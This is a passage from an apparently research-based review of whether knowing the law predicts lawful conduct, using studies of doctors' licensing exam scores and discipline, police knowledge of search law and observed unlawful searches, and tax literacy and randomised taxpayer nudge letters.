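In *Exploring the relationships between USMLE performance and disciplinary action in practice*, Cuddy and colleagues (2017) studied US medical graduates' scores on the national licensing exam. Wakeford and colleagues report that doctors with lower scores on Step 1 (biomedical science) and Step 2 (clinical knowledge) were more likely to be sanctioned by a state medical board.

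A later study of the same licensing exam, *An examination of the associations among USMLE Step 3 scores and likelihood of disciplinary action*, covered 275,392 specialists who had passed Step 3, the final part, between 2000 and 2017. Doctors whose total Step 3 score was one standard deviation higher had 23 per cent lower odds of being disciplined. The odds were 17 per cent lower for the same difference in multiple-choice scores and 11 per cent lower for case simulation scores. When the analysis included all parts of the exam, clinical knowledge scores from Step 2 still predicted discipline, but biomedical science scores from Step 1 did not.

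Everyone in that sample had passed the exam and gone on to gain a specialist certificate, so range restriction may have weakened the link.

### Complaints against Canadian doctors

Canada introduced a national clinical skills exam in the early 1990s. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed all 3,424 doctors who took the exam between 1993 and 1996 and gained a licence in Ontario or Quebec. The sample includes 52 doctors who never passed the exam, because regulators let them practise while the requirement was being phased in.

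By March 2005 patients had filed 1,116 complaints against these doctors, and the regulators had upheld 696 of them. About one doctor in six (17.1 per cent) had at least one upheld complaint. Researchers have far more complaints to study than serious sanctions, but most of these complaints were much less serious than the cases in which lawyers lost their licences. None led to an immediate loss of licence, and about 90 per cent ended in a verbal or written warning. Most concerned doctors' attitude, communication or quality of care. Only 45 concerned what the regulators class as professionalism, such as conflicts of interest.

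The exam tested how well doctors communicated with actors playing patients. Doctors who scored in the lowest quarter had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 for those in the highest quarter. Adjusted for sex, specialty, province and country of training, the lowest quarter's rate was 1.52 times the highest quarter's.

Scores on other parts of the clinical exam, including taking a patient's history, examining the patient and problem-solving, had no relationship with complaints. The best single predictor was a written test of clinical decisions that concentrated on the points in a case where doctors tend to make harmful errors, so practical exams are not always better than written ones. This test also predicted complaints better than ordinary multiple-choice questions did. A test seems to predict best when it covers the situations that give rise to complaints.

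The results of the three countries' studies are easier to compare on a common scale. The table shows how much higher the risk was for a doctor whose score was two standard deviations lower. The UK and Canadian figures include the researchers' adjustments for doctors' characteristics. Those for the United States and the UK are converted from the published odds ratios:

| Exam | Outcome | Risk with a score two standard deviations lower |
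|---|---|---|
| US licensing exam, Step 3 total | Discipline by a state board | 1.7 times the odds |
| UK physicians' first written paper | Sanction by the regulator | 2.1 times the odds |
| UK physicians' clinical exam | Sanction by the regulator | 2.0 times the odds |
| Canadian multiple-choice questions | Upheld complaints | 1.3 times the rate |
| Canadian communication score | Upheld complaints | 1.4 times the rate |
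| Canadian clinical decisions test | Upheld complaints | 1.5 times the rate |

The communication score came from only three or four of the exam's 20 cases, so it was not very reliable, and Tamblyn and colleagues think its true link to complaints is probably stronger. But a doctor's type of work predicted complaints better than any of the scores. After adjustment, surgeons had 2.4 times the complaint rate of doctors in medical specialties such as internal medicine, and family doctors had 1.8 times. The researchers could not adjust for how many patients each doctor saw, which may explain part of these differences. As with solo lawyers, some kinds of practice may produce more complaints.

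### Past behaviour as a rival predictor

To predict how someone will behave, regulators could look at how that person has behaved already. Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues compared this approach with exam scores in *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (2005). They matched 235 graduates of three US medical schools whom state boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003 with 469 graduates of the same schools and similar years who had clean records. Research staff then searched the student files for criticism of each person's behaviour, without knowing which doctors had been disciplined.

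Of the 740 violations the boards recorded, 74 per cent involved unprofessional behaviour, such as drug or alcohol use, negligence, sexual misconduct or fraud. Only 6 per cent fell under incompetence, a category that also included health problems. The study therefore comes closer to measuring law-abiding conduct than the UK and Canadian studies do.

The files recorded unprofessional behaviour by 39 per cent of the disciplined doctors and 19 per cent of the others. After adjustment for sex, specialty, admission test scores and failed courses, students with such a record had three times the odds of later discipline. The strongest warning sign was severe irresponsibility, such as repeatedly missing clinics or failing to follow up on patients' care. Students who behaved this way had more than eight times the odds of later discipline, but that figure is very uncertain because it is based on only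 24 students.

Academic measures predicted discipline less well. Each additional course that a student failed at the first attempt in the first two years multiplied the odds of discipline by 1.6. Lower scores on the medical school admission test also predicted discipline. A student who scored two standard deviations below a classmate, a wide gap within this group, had a little under twice the odds. Scores on the first part of the licensing exam did not predict discipline when the researchers added them to the model, although nearly 30 per cent of the doctors were missing either these scores or their college science grades.

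The researchers also estimated how much discipline each factor might account for. They multiplied the share of disciplined doctors who had the factor by (*RR* − 1)/*RR*, where *RR* is the adjusted relative risk. For unprofessional behaviour, this is 0.39 × 2/3, or 26 per cent. The figures were 7 per cent for failing early courses and 1 per cent for low admission test scores. Removing a factor would prevent that share of discipline only if the factor caused it, which a study of this design cannot establish.

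The comparison slightly favours past behaviour over test scores. Medical schools had already selected students on the admission test but knew much less about how they would behave on a ward. These students' scores had only about 60 per cent of the spread found among everyone who took the test, and this range restriction probably weakened the link between scores and disciplinary action. Teachers may also have written more critical comments about students who were struggling academically. But past behaviour remained the best predictor after the researchers adjusted for failed courses.

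A record of unprofessional behaviour as a student would still be a poor basis for excluding people. Suppose that boards eventually discipline 20 of every 1,000 graduates. Based on the study's percentages, about 196 of the 1,000 would have such a record, and boards would later discipline about 8 of them but not the other 188. Boards would also discipline 12 graduates who had no such record. Papadakis and colleagues note that doctors are likely to become more professional with training and experience, and they recommend identifying students who behave unprofessionally to help them.

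Applicants' histories were also very poor predictors among Connecticut lawyers, but those lawyers had described their own pasts, whereas the medical students' teachers had recorded what they saw the students do at work.

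## Police: knowledge of search law and lawful searches

Police officers use search law in their daily work, often with only seconds to decide and no chance to look up the rule. Researchers have tested how well officers know this law. They have also watched officers search people, which measures conduct without relying on complaints or sanctions.

### What the law requires

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. To search a home, officers generally need a warrant, which a magistrate should issue only if there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence in a particular place. The Supreme Court allows many other searches without a warrant. For example, officers can briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion of a crime, and can "frisk" the person (pat them down for weapons) if they reasonably believe the person is armed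 and dangerous. Under the exclusionary rule, courts may refuse to admit evidence that officers obtained by forbidden means (Oaks, 1970, *Studying the Exclusionary Rule in Search and Seizure*). According to Kinports, in *Culpability, Deterrence, and the Exclusionary Rule*, the Supreme Court now sees deterrence as the rule's only function. But the rule can deter only officers who know what the law forbids.

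### A videotaped test of 478 officers

In *Line Police Officer Knowledge of Search and Seizure Law* (1988), Memory and Smith tested 478 uniformed patrol officers in 52 US cities. The officers watched a video of six scenes from ordinary police work and answered 14 multiple-choice questions about what the police in the scenes could lawfully do, handing in each answer before the tape continued. Memory and Smith chose cities in states whose search law was no stricter than the Supreme Court's, so the same answers were correct everywhere. Two panels of legal experts checked the test, and one panel objected to one question, which it thought had two arguably correct answers.

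Memory and Smith gave the same test to several other groups:

| Group | Number tested | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol officers | 478 | 59.4% |
| State criminal trial judges | 36 | 58.9% |
| Elected district attorneys (chief local prosecutors) | 15 | 61.4% |
| Assistant prosecutors in one large city | 6 | 79.8% |
| University students on a criminal justice course | 27 | 49.5% |
| Technical college students | 7 | 43.9% |
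| Police trainees with no police experience, before search law training | 24 | 40.8% |
| Police trainees at another academy, just after search law training | 55 | 76.0% |

Someone who guessed every answer would score about 32 per cent on average. Officers answered an average of 8.3 questions correctly, only about two and a half more than the technical college students and inexperienced trainees, who had not studied search law. About one officer in six got six or fewer right.

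The comparison groups were small and not random. The judges were attending a course on constitutional criminal procedure, and Memory and Smith suspect they signed up because they felt weak in the subject. The officers were not a fully random sample either. Some departments sent whoever was available, and in a few the chief picked the officers. If chiefs picked their better officers, the average would overstate what patrol officers knew.

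In one scene, a reliable informant tells the police that a bartender is driving to another bar to deliver cocaine. Officers stop his car and search him but find no drugs. The next question asks what they can do about the car:

| Answer | Officers who chose it |
|---|---|
| They can search it for cocaine now, without a warrant (correct) | 18.8% |
| They have enough evidence to get a warrant, but must get one before searching | 56.5% |
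| They cannot search without a warrant and do not have enough evidence to get one | 24.7% |

The Supreme Court ruled in 1970 that police can search a movable car without a warrant if they have probable cause. Most judges got this question wrong too (only 27.8 per cent answered correctly).

An officer who acted on either wrong answer would not have broken the law, but would have gone to a magistrate unnecessarily or let the car go. Memory and Smith classified each wrong answer by whether it underestimated or overestimated police powers. About 27 per cent of all answers underestimated them and 14 per cent overestimated them, so only about a third of the mistakes would lead to an unlawful search if an officer acted on them.

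The overall score is therefore a poor measure of an officer's risk of searching unlawfully. Suppose two officers each get eight questions right, but one's wrong answers all underestimate police powers and the other's all overestimate them. The first officer will miss evidence, while the second will violate people's rights. A department that wanted to predict unlawful searches would need to count only the questions on which an officer overestimated police powers.

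### Why the researchers doubted the training

Memory and Smith concluded that training and experience were not very effective at giving officers usable knowledge of search law. They based this mainly on the small gap in knowledge between officers and people who had not studied the subject. Yet about 83 per cent of the officers worked for departments that reported regular training in search law, and departments scheduled an average of 6.6 hours a year.

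Officers in departments that scheduled more hours of training scored slightly lower, with a correlation of −0.21. Memory and Smith suggest that departments may schedule more training when they know that their officers are poorly informed. Officers who had received training more often tended to score higher, but this link was weak.

The researchers also thought that news of court decisions reached officers too slowly. They describe the correlation between a ruling's age and the share of officers who knew it as "remarkably high". The percentages they published for the 14 questions give a correlation of only about 0.2, although they may have calculated theirs differently. The correlation rises to about 0.7 if we exclude two questions, one on a 1985 ruling about taking suspects to a police station for fingerprinting, which almost all officers (96.4 per cent) knew, and one on the 1970 ruling on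 car searches, which few knew. Slow communication may well explain some of the officers' ignorance, but a test with one question per ruling cannot separate the effect of a ruling's age from that of how difficult or counter-intuitive it is.

Training can produce much higher scores. Trainees who took the test just after an intensive search law course averaged 76 per cent, and six of the 55 answered every question correctly. But seven still got half or more of the questions wrong. The trainees tested before instruction attended different academies, so the course may not explain the whole difference between the groups.

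What trainees learn may also fade. Officers who had finished basic training within the previous six months averaged 62.3 per cent, compared with 58.2 per cent for those who had finished seven to twelve months earlier. These groups had only 29 and 13 officers, so the difference could be due to chance. Over longer periods, Memory and Smith found no general relationship between scores and time since basic training.

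Officers rated question-and-answer sessions as the most helpful kind of instruction and reciting cases in class as the least helpful. Those who rated question-and-answer sessions more highly scored slightly better on the test. These ratings may be useful for designing a course, but they are not evidence that the sessions lead to more lawful searches.

### When the rule changes

An officer who learned a rule correctly can later break the law by following it. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled in *New York v. Belton* that police who arrested a car's occupant could search the passenger compartment. Lower courts increasingly allowed these searches even when the arrested person could no longer reach the car.

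The Court ended this practice in 2009 in *Arizona v. Gant*. Police had arrested a man for driving with a suspended licence, handcuffed him and locked him in a patrol car. They then searched his car and found cocaine and a gun. The Court held the search unconstitutional. Police can now search a passenger compartment because of an arrest only if the arrested person is unsecured and within reach of it, or if it is reasonable to believe that the car contains evidence of the offence that led to the arrest. They can still search on another legal basis, such as probable cause.

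The change would affect the answers to Memory and Smith's test. In one question, an officer has arrested a driver for not carrying his licence and for an embezzlement six months earlier. In the 1980s, the correct answer was that the arrest allowed the officer to search the passenger compartment. Nothing in the scene suggests that the car contains evidence of either offence, so under *Gant* that answer would be wrong unless the driver could still reach into the car.

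Totten and Cobkit (2017), in *Police Vehicle Searches Incident to Arrest*, surveyed the police chiefs of 250 large US cities in 2015 about the new rule from *Gant* and received 42 usable replies. Of the chiefs who replied, 88 per cent had heard of *Gant*, and 62 per cent knew that the *Belton* rule no longer applied. From a list of factors that officers might consider before searching, 95 per cent correctly chose the arrested person's ability to reach a weapon in the car, and 93 per cent chose the possibility that the car contained evidence of the crime.

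Chiefs did much worse on statements of the rule itself. Only 45 per cent recognised the part about the arrested person's reach as current law, and 51 per cent recognised the part about evidence. Totten and Cobkit suggest that people without legal training find abstract rules harder than a list of practical factors. The survey's wording may also have lowered the scores. One statement said that police could search only if the arrested person was within reach, and another said that they could search only to find evidence of the crime. *Gant* allows searches in both situations, so each statement is false if read literally, and a chief who knew the rule could have disagreed with both.

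Most chiefs (60 per cent) also thought that officers should consider whether they could get a warrant. The law does not require this for searches under *Gant*, so an officer who did so would be more careful than necessary.

Chiefs' knowledge did not differ significantly by education, length of service or whether their department had provided recent training on vehicle searches. But with 42 replies, the study could have detected only large differences. The chiefs who answered may also have been unusually confident about the subject.

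Earlier studies of more junior officers found similar weaknesses. Totten and Cobkit cite a 1998 survey by Perrin and colleagues, mostly of officers and detectives in one California county, in which respondents answered only about half of the search law questions correctly. In a 1979 study by Eugene Hyman, supervisors and senior officers scored only slightly better than the average officer.

### What officers say they would do

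Testing officers' knowledge of the law does not show whether they would obey the rules they know, so Heffernan and Lovely (1991) examined both in *Evaluating the Fourth Amendment Exclusionary Rule*. They gave officers in four police departments in the north-eastern United States a questionnaire describing possible searches. They used the answers to compare the officers' views of what was lawful with the actual law, and to find out whether officers would carry out searches they believed to be illegal.

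Around a quarter of the time, even extensively trained officers misjudged whether an action was lawful. In at least one scenario, some officers were willing to conduct a search they believed was illegal. Totten and Cobkit summarise the results as unintentional mistakes by about a third of respondents and knowing violations by another 15 per cent.

These figures suggest that a third of officers would search unlawfully by mistake and 15 per cent would do so knowingly. If so, teaching every officer the law perfectly would leave roughly 30 per cent of the violators unaffected. The true share could be higher, because some of the mistaken officers might search even if they knew it was illegal. Officers may also be reluctant to admit on a questionnaire that they would break the law, or they may behave differently on the street.

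### What observers saw

Gould and Mastrofski (2004, *Suspect Searches*) used direct observations of police searches in a medium-sized American city. They judged each search against the applicable constitutional standards, so their results did not depend on officers' accounts or on whether a case reached court.

Harcourt's *Unconstitutional Police Searches and Collective Responsibility* reports the researchers' conservative estimate that 30 per cent of the 115 searches violated the Fourth Amendment. If these searches were a random sample of those in the city, the citywide figure would probably be between 22 and 38 per cent. Among the stop-and-frisk searches observed, 46 per cent were unconstitutional.

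The vast majority of the unconstitutional searches led to no arrest, charge or citation, so courts would not have known about them. If an officer frisks someone unlawfully, finds nothing and lets them go, there is no evidence for a court to exclude.

Officers in Memory and Smith's study seem to have known that they could frisk people, but not when they couldn't, which may help explain the high rate of unlawful frisks. The basic question about frisks, which 92 per cent answered correctly, described a lawful frisk of an angry driver after an officer had just seen a knife on the seat of his truck. Another question described a search of a bar for drugs, where the police had a warrant but no reason to think that the customers were dangerous. Police cannot frisk customers in that situation, but 63 per cent of officers thought that they could.

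The two studies took place years apart and involved different officers, so comparing them does not show that ignorance caused the unlawful frisks. An observer can see that a frisk was unjustified but not what the officer believed about the law. To find out whether better-informed officers search more lawfully, researchers would have to test officers' knowledge of the law and observe the same officers' searches.

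### Mistaken and deliberate violations

An unlawful search is a mistaken violation if the officer believes it is lawful, and a deliberate one if the officer believes it is not. The person searched suffers the same intrusion either way, but teaching the law can directly prevent only mistaken violations. To prevent deliberate ones, training would have to make officers less willing to break rules they already know.

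The question about the bar shows why it is hard to separate what officers knew from what they intended to do. After the test, officers consistently told Memory that they would frisk the customers for their own protection even if it were unlawful. Some who answered incorrectly may have chosen the answer they wanted to be true. If so, correcting them might not have changed how they searched.

Some officers also search when they are unsure of the law. In a 1986 survey of more than 200 officers in two cities, which Totten and Cobkit cite, 19 per cent admitted carrying out legally questionable searches at least once a month. Only 4 per cent said they knowingly carried out invalid searches that often. An officer who suspects that a search is unlawful but doesn't check is partly to blame for the mistake. Clear rules might help this officer, and so might a supervisor who asks for the legal basis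 of each search.

US courts also consider whether the police were to blame for a violation. When the Supreme Court applied the exclusionary rule to the states in *Mapp v. Ohio* in 1961, the rule covered even inadvertent violations. According to the legal text *§ 20.06 When the Exclusionary Rule Does Not Apply*, the Court has since moved towards limiting the rule to cases where the police were to blame. Heffernan and Lovely opposed a general exception for officers' good-faith mistakes, and argued that excluding evidence was the "least undesirable remedy" for violations that were not egregious.

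In 2014 the Court went further in *Heien v. North Carolina*, a case about a vehicle stop over an alleged equipment violation. It held that a stop can be constitutional even if the officer misunderstood the law, as long as the mistake was reasonable. Ordinary people seldom get such leniency, and Julio Marrero, the prison guard who misread New York's gun laws, did not.

Justice Kagan, who agreed with the decision, wrote that courts should excuse such mistakes only in "exceedingly rare" cases. *The Harms of Heien* (Logan, 2024) examined more than 270 cases, decided by June 2023, in which state and lower federal courts relied on *Heien* to decide whether to excuse a mistake of law. The courts judged the mistake reasonable in 67 per cent of them. Some of the cases involved arrests, which intrude on people much more than vehicle stops do. The share of all police mistakes that are reasonable could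 be different, because most mistakes never reach a court and prosecutors may avoid relying on *Heien* when the mistake is obvious.

Ngov (2018), in *Police Ignorance and Mistake of Law Under the Fourth Amendment*, argues that excusing officers' reasonable mistakes of law removes their incentive to learn the law and lets them disguise deliberate violations as mistakes. The argument is plausible, but Ngov probably overstates the effect on learning. Judges can still exclude evidence when they find an officer's mistake unreasonable, and many officers need to know the law to pass their training. Ngov's concern about false claims is harder to answer, because a judge usually has to infer what an officer believed from the officer's testimony.

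### Supervision, incentives and weak consequences

Learning that a search is unlawful may not stop officers who expect no consequences for it. The officers in Memory and Smith's study had an average of 9.3 years of police experience. Among those who answered each question, 76 per cent had never had a prosecutor drop a case because they or a partner had searched unlawfully, and 87 per cent knew of no officer whom a department had disciplined over a search or seizure. About one officer in 25 reported being sued over a search. Some officers may have faced no consequences because they searched lawfully, but the researchers concluded that departmental discipline, as it then operated, was unlikely to be a significant deterrent.

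Even when a case reaches court, the judge may not learn what happened. Gershowitz and Lewis (2023) argue in *Laundering Police Lies* that trial judges sometimes believe false police testimony because they are busy, many used to be prosecutors, and officers who testify regularly have often been honest in the past. Officers could exploit their legal knowledge to make such lies more convincing, since an officer who knows exactly what justifies a frisk also knows what to tell the judge.

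Departments also influence whether officers take the law seriously. Stephen Wasby's 1978 study of police training, cited by Totten and Cobkit, found that recruits learned little criminal procedure. Instructors often spoke negatively about the law when they discussed it, especially rules that protected defendants, and seldom stressed the need to comply. A recruit could leave such a class knowing the rule but believing that good officers find ways around it.

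Unlawful searches can be a department-wide problem. The US Department of Justice opened 68 civil rights investigations of law enforcement agencies between 1994 and 2016, and 29 of them involved allegations of unlawful stops, searches or seizures, according to PBS's *Quiz* (2016). Because the Justice Department investigates agencies that already appear to have serious problems, these figures do not show how common unlawful searches are elsewhere.

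Some research suggests that officers can learn the law and change how they search when courts exclude their evidence. Totten and Cobkit describe a study in which Myron Orfield interviewed Chicago narcotics officers. The officers generally understood why courts had excluded evidence in their cases, and said these decisions made them more careful about searching without a warrant. Exclusion had also led to new training programmes. These were the officers' own accounts, but they suggest that training may work better when officers know that mistakes will lose them cases.

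Memory and Smith also found that officers who knew of more cases in which a court had ruled on a search by them or a colleague scored higher on the test, but the correlation was weak (0.14). These officers may have learned the law from the hearings, much as French offenders seem to have learned a sentencing rule at their own trials. But 47 per cent of the officers who answered knew of no such ruling. Narcotics officers probably get feedback from courts more often than patrol officers do, because their work depends on finding evidence that prosecutors can use.

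Memory and Smith recommended that prosecutors tell officers whenever they drop a case because of an unlawful search. They also suggested that departments reward knowledge of search law with promotion or pay. Telling officers about dropped cases would connect the law to their own conduct, while rewarding knowledge would give them a reason to learn the rules but not necessarily to follow them. Neither measure would address unlawful frisks that find nothing, unless a supervisor reviewed those too.

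## Taxpayers: knowledge of tax law and honest reporting

Police officers who know search law can follow it or find better ways around it. Taxpayers who know tax law have the same two options, but they can also use the law to pay less without breaking any rule. In *The economic psychology of tax behaviour*, Kirchler (2007) quotes the economist Agnar Sandmo's distinction between evasion, which is illegally failing to report taxable income, and avoidance, which is using loopholes within the law. This makes tax a difficult test of whether knowing the law leads people to obey it. Learning a rule may correct an honest mistake, reveal a lawful saving or show someone which income the tax authority cannot easily check.

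### How better knowledge changes a tax bill

Suppose a translator earns 30,000 from companies that report their payments to the tax authority, and another 4,000 in cash from private lessons. She spends 4,000 on equipment, which the law allows her to deduct. The tax rate is 20 per cent, so she owes 6,000. What she actually pays depends on which rules she knows and whether she follows them:

| What she knows and does | Income reported, after deductions | Tax paid | Result |
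|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the lessons are tax-free and does not know about the deduction | 30,000 | 6,000 | Right amount, by luck |
| Learns only that the lessons are taxable | 34,000 | 6,800 | 800 too much |
| Learns only about the deduction | 26,000 | 5,200 | 800 too little, by mistake |
| Learns both rules and follows them | 30,000 | 6,000 | Right amount |
| Learns both rules, but leaves out the lessons because nobody else reports them | 26,000 | 5,200 | 800 too little, deliberately |

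If she starts in the first row, better knowledge can raise her tax, lower it or leave it unchanged, so the amount she pays is a poor measure of compliance unless researchers also know what she owes. Even an audit that finds the missing 800 may not show whether she made a mistake or evaded tax, because her return is the same in the third and fifth rows.

The boundary between lawful and unlawful tax savings is not always clear either. Kirchler describes an interpretation of Austrian law that places circumvention between avoidance and evasion. Circumvention covers arrangements that defeat the purpose of the law. People who do this have to correct their returns and pay the tax but are not fined, while those who evade tax can face prison or fines of up to double the amount evaded.

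Sandmo compares a house painter who does some extra work off the books with a wealthy investor who hires a lawyer to look for tax havens. Only the painter breaks the law, although many people might see little moral difference between them. If both simply want to pay less tax, legal knowledge has given the investor a lawful way to do it. A study that counted violations would rate the investor as more law-abiding despite the same motive.

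### What US audits found

The opportunity to hide income seems to matter a great deal. According to figures Kirchler cites, US taxpayers voluntarily reported 99.5 per cent of wages and salaries in 1988, but only 41.4 per cent of self-employed income. Employers report wages to the tax authority and usually withhold the tax, so employees have little chance to hide what they earn. Ignorance of the law probably explains only a small part of the gap. A restaurant owner may misunderstand the rules on expenses, but almost certainly knows that the restaurant's takings are taxable.

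Mistakes are still common. An analysis of 1988 audit data found that 60 per cent of middle-income taxpayers understated their tax, 26 per cent got it right and 14 per cent overstated it. People who overstate their tax are unlikely to be cheating. Kirchler assumes that honest mistakes are equally likely in either direction, which would mean that another 14 per cent understated their tax by accident and that 54 per cent (26 + 14 + 14) meant to report honestly.

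The assumption may be wrong, because there is no reason to expect people to forget a source of income, which lowers their tax, as often as they forget a deduction, which raises it. People may also check their return more carefully when the bill looks too high. If honest mistakes more often lower the bill, more than 54 per cent of these taxpayers were trying to report honestly.

Teaching people the rules would reduce the tax paid by those who overpay. A tax authority that judged a course by the revenue it raised might therefore call it a failure even if it made returns more accurate.

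### Surveys that ask about both knowledge and compliance

Some writers expect better-informed taxpayers to be more honest. *We Learn Not for School but for Life*, an article on tax literacy (the ability to understand and apply tax rules), argues that formal education shapes attitudes and encourages people to disclose all their income. Many surveys have examined tax literacy, but they are a weak way to test whether it makes people more compliant.

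A Turkish review by Yelman, İnal and Beşel (2023), in *Vergi Okuryazarlığına Yönelik Ampirik Çalışmalar*, found 51 empirical studies of tax literacy. All used questionnaires, usually with five-point response scales. The reviewers note that researchers have rarely used tests with right and wrong answers. Someone who strongly agrees that they understand which income is taxable may be well informed or just confident.

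If respondents report both their knowledge and their compliance, the two answers can be correlated even when knowledge has no effect on conduct. People who want to make a good impression may exaggerate both. If that wish correlates at 0.5 with each answer, and nothing else connects the answers, they will correlate with each other at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

That correlation would probably be statistically significant even in a fairly small survey. For example, Sritharan, Salleh and Chang (2025), in *Routine Activity Theory, Tax Knowledge, and Tax Compliance*, studied the link between tax knowledge and compliance among high-earning university staff in Malaysia. They sampled 500 people, received 419 responses and analysed the 172 valid ones. With 172 people, any correlation above about 0.15 is significant at the usual threshold, so a significant result from a survey of this size could still be explained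 by respondents' wish to make a good impression.

Researchers also sometimes measure attitudes instead of conduct, though a person can condemn cheating on taxes and still leave cash earnings off a return. *Unobscuring the concept of tax morale* (2025) reviewed research on tax morale, the willingness to pay tax without being forced to, and found that the most common measure was a single question about whether cheating on taxes is justifiable.

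Learning about tax does not always change people's attitudes to it. *The Impact of Tax Knowledge on the Perceptions of Tax Fairness* studied students on an introductory tax course in New Zealand. Contrary to earlier research, learning more about tax did not have the expected effect on how fair they thought the tax system was or on their attitudes to compliance. Students who have had little income to report may respond differently from business owners.

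Experiments can have the same measurement problem. For *Appeals to civic virtue versus attention to self interest*, McGraw and Scholz showed taxpayers one of two videos in early 1988, when Americans were receiving the first tax forms to reflect a major reform. One video emphasised civic duty and the reform's effects on society, while the other explained how the reform would affect viewers personally and how they could reduce their tax. The researchers relied on participants' own reports of their compliance. Someone who had started to evade tax might report full compliance, as might someone who had learned a lawful way to pay less and was answering honestly.

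A better measure of knowledge compares what people believe about tax with the actual rules. In *Tax Misperception and Its Effects on Decision Making*, Blaufus, Cirvi and colleagues (2020) reviewed 127 studies of how people misperceive taxes and how this affects their decisions. They note that most research on taxes and decision-making assumes people know their tax burden accurately.

### What the meta-analyses of surveys add

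*Factors informing tax compliance* (Reddy, Moodley and Olugbara, 2024), a meta-analysis of 45 studies from 2015 to 2020, sorts the influences on compliance into nine groups, including tax administration, tax policy and tax morale. Tax knowledge is not one of the groups, so the analysis gives no separate estimate of its effect. The researchers conclude that people respond well to tax policies that are easy to understand. But a clear policy might improve compliance by saving people time, even if they learn nothing new about the law.

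The study's main figure is also hard to interpret. Reddy and colleagues report that various factors influence compliance "with an average effect of 35%", but they write that they used each study's response rate as its effect size. The 35 per cent therefore appears to be the average share of people who answered the surveys, which does not measure how much any factor changes compliance.

They also sorted 94 factors by their association with compliance and found 55 positive, 32 negative and 7 neutral. This count weights every factor equally, so a small association in a weak survey counts as much as a large effect in a good experiment.

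An older and much larger set of meta-analyses covers general education. In *Tax compliance across sociodemographic categories*, Hofmann, Voracek and colleagues (2017) combined 459 survey samples covering 614,286 people in 111 countries. The average correlation between education and compliance was practically zero (−0.02). Compliance was slightly more closely related to age (0.12).

Many graduates have never studied tax, so education is only a rough proxy for tax knowledge. Still, if educated people knew more about tax and that knowledge strongly improved compliance, we might expect education and compliance to be positively correlated. Education might make people better informed but also lead some of them into work with more opportunities to avoid or evade tax. These two effects could cancel out in an average across whole populations.

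### What letters tell taxpayers

Tax authorities have run many randomised trials of messages to taxpayers, and they can usually see from their own records what people did next. But most of these trials test whether a message makes people pay or file, and few of the messages teach tax law.

Antinyan and Asatryan (2024), in *Nudging for Tax Compliance*, collected 73 of these studies from about 40 countries. They divided the messages into several types:

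- *Reminders* use neutral language. One from Rwanda's tax authority gave the deadline for filing a company tax return and said where to find more information.
- *Appeals to tax morale* give people a reason to contribute. Some explain that taxes fund services such as education and health. Others say that most people pay on time, or describe tax as a moral duty. A letter from the commune of Trimbach said that it would suffer if taxpayers did not contribute their share.
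- *Deterrence messages* describe the possibility of an audit or penalty. One told people that an unpaid debt of 1,000 Argentine pesos would cost them 268 pesos in arrears by the end of the year, and that the municipality could take legal action.

A remaining group included instructions for filing a return, information about tax-deductible donations, and changes to the text and images in communications, such as those De Neve and colleagues tested in 2021. These messages come closest to explaining the law, but they vary too much for an average effect to show how well any one of them worked. Antinyan and Asatryan therefore have no separate estimate of the effect of teaching people tax rules.

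### Comparing the effects

The researchers had to account for two kinds of control group. In some trials the control group received nothing, so the measured effect of a deterrence letter included both the effect of being reminded and the extra effect of the threat. In others the control group received a reminder, so the trial measured only the extra effect of the threat. Comparing the two kinds of trial gives an estimate of the effect of a reminder alone.

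Antinyan and Asatryan found that about 25 per cent of taxpayers complied without receiving any message. A reminder raised this by 2.7 percentage points. Adding an appeal to tax morale or another non-threatening message raised it by a further 1.4 points, while adding a deterrence message to the reminder raised it by a further 3.2. The table converts these results into numbers of people:

| Message | Taxpayers complying, out of every 1,000 | Increase compared with no message |
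|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | – |
| Reminder | 277 | 27 |
| Reminder with a non-threatening message | 291 | 41 |
| Reminder with a deterrence message | 309 | 59 |

Even after receiving the most effective type of message, about 690 of every 1,000 taxpayers still had not complied. The starting compliance rate of 25 per cent is unusually low because more than half of the estimates come from trials with people who had already missed a deadline. The rate therefore does not show how honest taxpayers are in general.

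The figures include everyone the authority meant to contact, whether or not they read the letter. If only two-thirds of people read a reminder and it had no effect on the others, an average gain of 2.7 points would mean a gain of about 4 points among those who read it.

Deterrence messages did better than non-threatening ones, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. Within the same trials, the gap was about 2.4 points. The three kinds of moral appeal did not differ clearly from one another. The estimates of 3.2 and 2.7 points are too uncertain to show that a threat adds more than the reminder itself.

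The success of reminders shows that people do not always act on rules they know. Many people who receive a reminder probably know that they have to pay tax, but have forgotten the deadline or put off paying. Antinyan and Asatryan attribute the effect of reminders to limited attention. A tax law test a month earlier might not have distinguished those who would pay on time from those who would forget.

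Deterrence messages do not change the actual audit rate or penalties, so they must work by making people think about them or by changing what people expect them to be. Those expectations need not become more accurate, because a vague warning could lead people to expect more audits than the authority carries out and to pay more tax as a result.

Antinyan and Asatryan suggest that appeals to tax morale may have weaker results because tax authorities are better at changing what people believe about audits than what they believe about morality or public services. The weaker results therefore do not prove that people care more about money than duty.

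### What the trials measured

Most of the outcomes are yes-or-no measures, such as whether someone filed a return or paid a bill. About 60 per cent of the main estimates concern payment and about 20 per cent concern filing. Antinyan and Asatryan also analysed these outcomes separately:

| Message | Effect on paying | Effect on filing |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 2.9 points | 1.6 points |
| Extra effect of a non-threatening message | 1.5 points | 1.3 points |
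| Extra effect of a deterrence message | 3.5 points | 3.6 points |

None of the effects on filing was statistically significant, because only 12 papers measured filing. The estimates are similar in size to those for payment, except for reminders, where the estimate is smaller, so the messages may well have affected both filing and payment.

Neither outcome shows whether a return was honest. A reminder could get the translator in the example to file early and pay the full amount on her return, but she could still evade tax by leaving out the income from her cash lessons. When the researchers added studies of how much people reported or paid, the messages still tended to improve compliance. But the studies measured these amounts too differently for the researchers to calculate an average effect in money.

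Some of the gains may also be temporary. Effects measured more than two months after the message were about 1.4 points smaller than those measured earlier, although this difference was only marginally significant. If a letter leads someone to pay in the third week instead of the tenth, it will appear to work when payments are counted after one month but not after three. The authority still benefits from receiving the money sooner, but the letter hasn't increased the number of people who pay.

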